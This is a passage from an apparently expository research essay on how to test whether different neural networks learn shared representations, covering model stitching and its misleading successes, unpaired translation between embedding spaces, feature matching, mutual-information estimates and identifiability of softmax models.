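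*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that this evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast, and learners may likewise form similar abstractions because they face similar data and pressures to compress it. Such convergence doesn't show that the abstraction is a feature of the world that very different learners would also find. The photographs and captions in the Platonic experiments all come from people, who have similar senses and interests.

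The post's main example is image classifiers that agree with people on ordinary photographs. A barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make such a classifier label it a toaster, so its concept of an apple differs from the human one. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the changes needed to alter those answers became meaningful to people. For instance, the change that turned the label from elephant to dinosaur made the elephant green and added spikes. The human-like concept therefore depended on both the classifier's design and the photographs.

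One reader replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. That may be true, but comparing networks trained on human data can't test it. A test would need learners with very different data and designs, and a way to identify the variables they share.

### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the first layers of network B, the sender, and connect them to the last layers of network A, the receiver. They freeze both networks and train only a small connecting layer, the stitch. The stitching penalty is the increase in error compared with the intact receiver:

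penalty = min over s of L(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A),

where L is the error on the task and s is any stitch of the permitted kind.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced a version of this test in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched together image classifiers trained from different random seeds, with at most 3% additional error at every layer. For convolutional networks, their stitch applied the same linear map at every position in the image. They also stitched networks trained without labels to networks trained with labels, with at most 5% additional error. In one such comparison on CIFAR-10, the additional error never exceeded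 3%, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

Stitching can also show that one representation is more useful than another. Bansal and colleagues attached the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images to the later layers of one trained on 10,000, and the combination did better than the second network alone. A symmetric score such as CKA could only have shown that the two networks differed. Stitching can also ignore irrelevant activity. Adding 1,000 neurons with random values to a network lowers CKA, but the stitch can give those neurons a weight of zero.

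The stitch might solve the task itself, so Bansal and colleagues tested an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. Their stitches therefore couldn't make every representation usable, but pairs that were stitched successfully may still represent different things.

A successful stitch sets a minimum on the sender's information about the labels. If a stitched network classifies ten equally common classes with 95% accuracy, Fano's inequality implies that the sender's representation contains at least 2.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class. The accuracy doesn't show which features of the image provide those bits.

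### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches between small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the sender's layer came much later in its network than the receiver's layer. They suggested that the stitch produces a different representation from the one the receiver normally gets, but one that leads to similar answers.

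*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested this danger with networks that had learned different things. The first test used images of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour. One network had learned to classify by colour and another by shape. The colour network could be stitched to the shape network at every layer tried, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. Because colour identifies the digit in these images, the two networks share information about the class even though they respond to different features.

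They then gave the sender only patches of colour, with no digits. The receiver had been trained on grey digits and classified them with 99.0% accuracy. After training on the colour patches, the stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every stitching position.

Another test used no sender network. The researchers made ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to create thousands of examples around each. A stitch could also connect these clusters to an image classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of their harder tests. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. "Stylized" images have altered textures, which force a network to rely more on shape.

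| Sender and receiver | First position | Third position | Last position | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet classifier | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet classifier (ten classes) to birdsong classifier | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet classifier to stylized-image classifier | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized-image classifier to ImageNet classifier | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

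The stitch succeeds in these cases because it only has to match clusters. A linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten targets. There are 3.6 million ways to pair ten clusters with ten classes, and the labels used to train the stitch determine which pairing it learns. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself so that each digit received the next digit's label, and this worked especially well in the later layers.

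They reject the idea that such results show a shared model of reality, because it is hard to see what photographs, birdsong and random noise would have in common. This is a strong objection to using stitching as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, though Huh and colleagues rely mainly on similarity scores. Unlike the original method, most of these experiments also train and test the stitch on a task the receiver never learned. Some stitches failed, particularly at early layers, so the test still detects whether a sender separates the classes in a form the receiver can use.

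A stricter test could train the stitch on some classes and evaluate it on others, so that it could not learn from the labels where to map each test cluster.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says the misleading results arise because standard stitching does not account for which input changes each network ignores. As another remedy, it proposes a stitch that has to reproduce the receiver's internal activity at every stage from the stitch to the layer before the output, not just the final answers. Requiring a match only at the stitch can be too strict, because later layers may ignore some of the differences.

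Stitching isn't completely independent of the similarity scores either. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, limits the error after stitching. It also suggests using a randomly initialized sender to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. Researchers could report this measurement, a numerical version of Bansal and colleagues' check, with every result.

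### Translation without paired data

A stitching layer is trained on labels, and most translators between representations are trained on matched pairs. If flexible enough, either can create a correspondence that didn't exist before training. A linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 589,824 adjustable weights and can fit up to 768 linearly independent training pairs exactly, even if the pairings are shuffled. The only way to tell whether the map captures a real correspondence is to test it on new pairs.

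Jha and colleagues (2025) removed the pairs from training in their method for translating between the embedding spaces of text models. An embedding is the vector that a model produces for a whole text. Koepke and colleagues call this approach translation by cycle consistency. One translator maps vectors from space A to space B, a second maps them back, and each vector should return to where it started. The translated vectors should also have the same distribution as real vectors in B.

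These requirements don't guarantee the right translation. Suppose two models both place four equally common cards at the corners of a square, in the same order. Eight rotations and reflections map the square onto itself. All eight are reversible and give the right distribution, but only one maps every card to the same card in the other model. If the four points formed a shape with no symmetry, only one rotation or reflection would fit, but a translator that could bend the space freely would still have many wrong solutions.

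Researchers therefore need to check the translations against true pairs kept out of training. A high success rate is then much stronger evidence than a successful stitch, because the translator was trained without the answers. There are 100! ways to match 100 items, so finding the correct one takes 525 bits, which here must come from the arrangement of the two sets of vectors and the translator's built-in biases. But if researchers train several translators and use true pairs to choose the best one, some of the information comes from that choice, possibly as much as 3 bits in the example of the square.

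Schnaus and colleagues (2025) tried the related task of matching images and language without any known pairs. Koepke and colleagues note that this experiment used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have only 100 classes each. They argue that results of this kind come from restricted settings and don't carry over to real collections of images and text. A translator could match 100 well-separated classes by their broad relationships even if the two models disagreed about individual photographs.

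Even perfect unpaired translation between two text models would show only that their vectors are arranged similarly enough to reveal which ones correspond. It would not identify a natural latent, because both models process the same kind of data and the translation covers all the information in the vectors at once.

### Matching individual features

Feature matching looks for specific variables by pairing neurons or features in one network with those that have the most similar activity in another. Li and colleagues (2015) matched neurons this way and found groups with overlapping functions. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found what they called Rosetta neurons, units that respond to similar visual concepts in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data.

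Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have also used the features that sparse autoencoders extract, as in the 2026 study *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

Mutual information can distinguish between pairs of single features, though not pairs of whole layers. Suppose a feature in a vision model is active for 1% of photographs, a feature in a language model is active for 1% of their captions, and each is active in 80% of the cases where the other is. Each feature has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and they share 0.053 bits. The remaining 0.028 bits are the uncertainty about one feature once the other is known, which is the kind of error that the redundancy condition measures.

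This also suggests how to search for natural latents. Daniel C, in *Daniel C's Shortform*, shows that the total redundancy error over n parts is

Σ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

Among variables with the same entropy, the best candidate for redundancy is therefore the one that shares the most information with the individual parts. Testing for mediation would also require checking whether photographs and captions are independent once all the matched features are known.

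One-to-one matching is much less flexible than a linear map because it only pairs each feature with a partner. But choosing the best partner from many candidates still produces matches by chance. Suppose every feature is active for 10 of 1,000 inputs. The best of 10,000 unrelated candidates will usually share two or three active inputs with a given feature, which gives a correlation of about 0.2 or 0.3. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring the match on another.

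A strong match on new inputs is good evidence for a shared variable, but two features can still match because the things that activate them occur together, as in the earlier example of animals on grass. A missing match is weaker evidence against a shared variable, because the autoencoder may have divided the two models' activity into features differently.

### Estimating shared information directly

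Another approach is to add noise to whole representations, as Goldfeld and colleagues did. The mutual information between the representations then depends on how the networks arrange their inputs.

In the earlier example, a network has 100 independent Gaussian directions of variance 1, and its copy has one direction enlarged 100 times. Without noise, the two share infinitely many bits, and their CKA is 0.10. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every neuron in both networks gives each ordinary direction a correlation of 0.50 with its partner, so each contributes 0.21 bits. The enlarged direction contributes 0.50 bits. The total is 21 bits, almost the same as for two noisy copies of the original network. Unlike CKA, this measure hardly changes when one direction is enlarged.

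However, the total depends heavily on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, the same pair shares 284 bits. Multiplying all activations by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by 100, so researchers have to justify the noise level before they compare networks.

Some models already add noise to their representations. A variational autoencoder represents each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point, and its training penalizes distributions that carry too much information about the input. The model therefore learns how precisely to represent each detail, and researchers can estimate how many bits two such representations share without adding noise themselves. But the estimate still depends on the strength of the penalty.

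Processing a representation can never add information about the other network, so a flexible translator can't create mutual information, but it can extract information that neither network could use. An estimate of 21 bits also doesn't identify the shared variables, which could be a few important categories or many small details of the background.

### When equal outputs imply similar representations

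Identifiability theory asks how far a model's outputs determine its internal representation. Many classifiers and language models calculate the probability of an answer y to an input x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for the answer, and the sum covers all possible answers y′. According to Lu and colleagues, Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that a broad class of such models is identifiable up to a linear transformation.

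The reasoning is short. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models give exactly the same probabilities, these values are the same in both. With d dimensions and enough different answers, d such equations determine f(x), so an invertible linear map turns one model's representation into the other's. The canonical correlations between the two representations are then all 1, but CKA and neighbour overlap can be lower because the map may stretch the space.

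This conclusion fails if the outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, and still have dissimilar representations. They also defined a stricter distance between outputs, and models that are close by that distance do have similar representations.

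For example, two models classify images into four equally common classes and place the classes at the corners of a square, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and 1, 3, 2, 4 in the other. In both models, the dot product f(x) · g(y) is 10 for the correct class, 0 for the two adjacent classes and −10 for the opposite one. Both therefore give the correct class a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence between their output distributions is 0.0007 bits. Yet no linear map takes every class's corner in one model to the same class's corner in the other, and linear CKA is 0.5.

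The models differ only in which wrong answer they make least likely. For an image of class 1, the first model gives class 3 a probability of about two in a billion, and the second gives it about one in 22,000. This difference barely affects the ordinary divergence because both probabilities are tiny, but the linear map in the exact theorem depends on the logarithms of such probabilities. Larger dot products would bring the divergence closer to zero without changing the CKA. Both representations determine the class, so the models share 2 bits about it, and a nonlinear decoder could translate between them without error.
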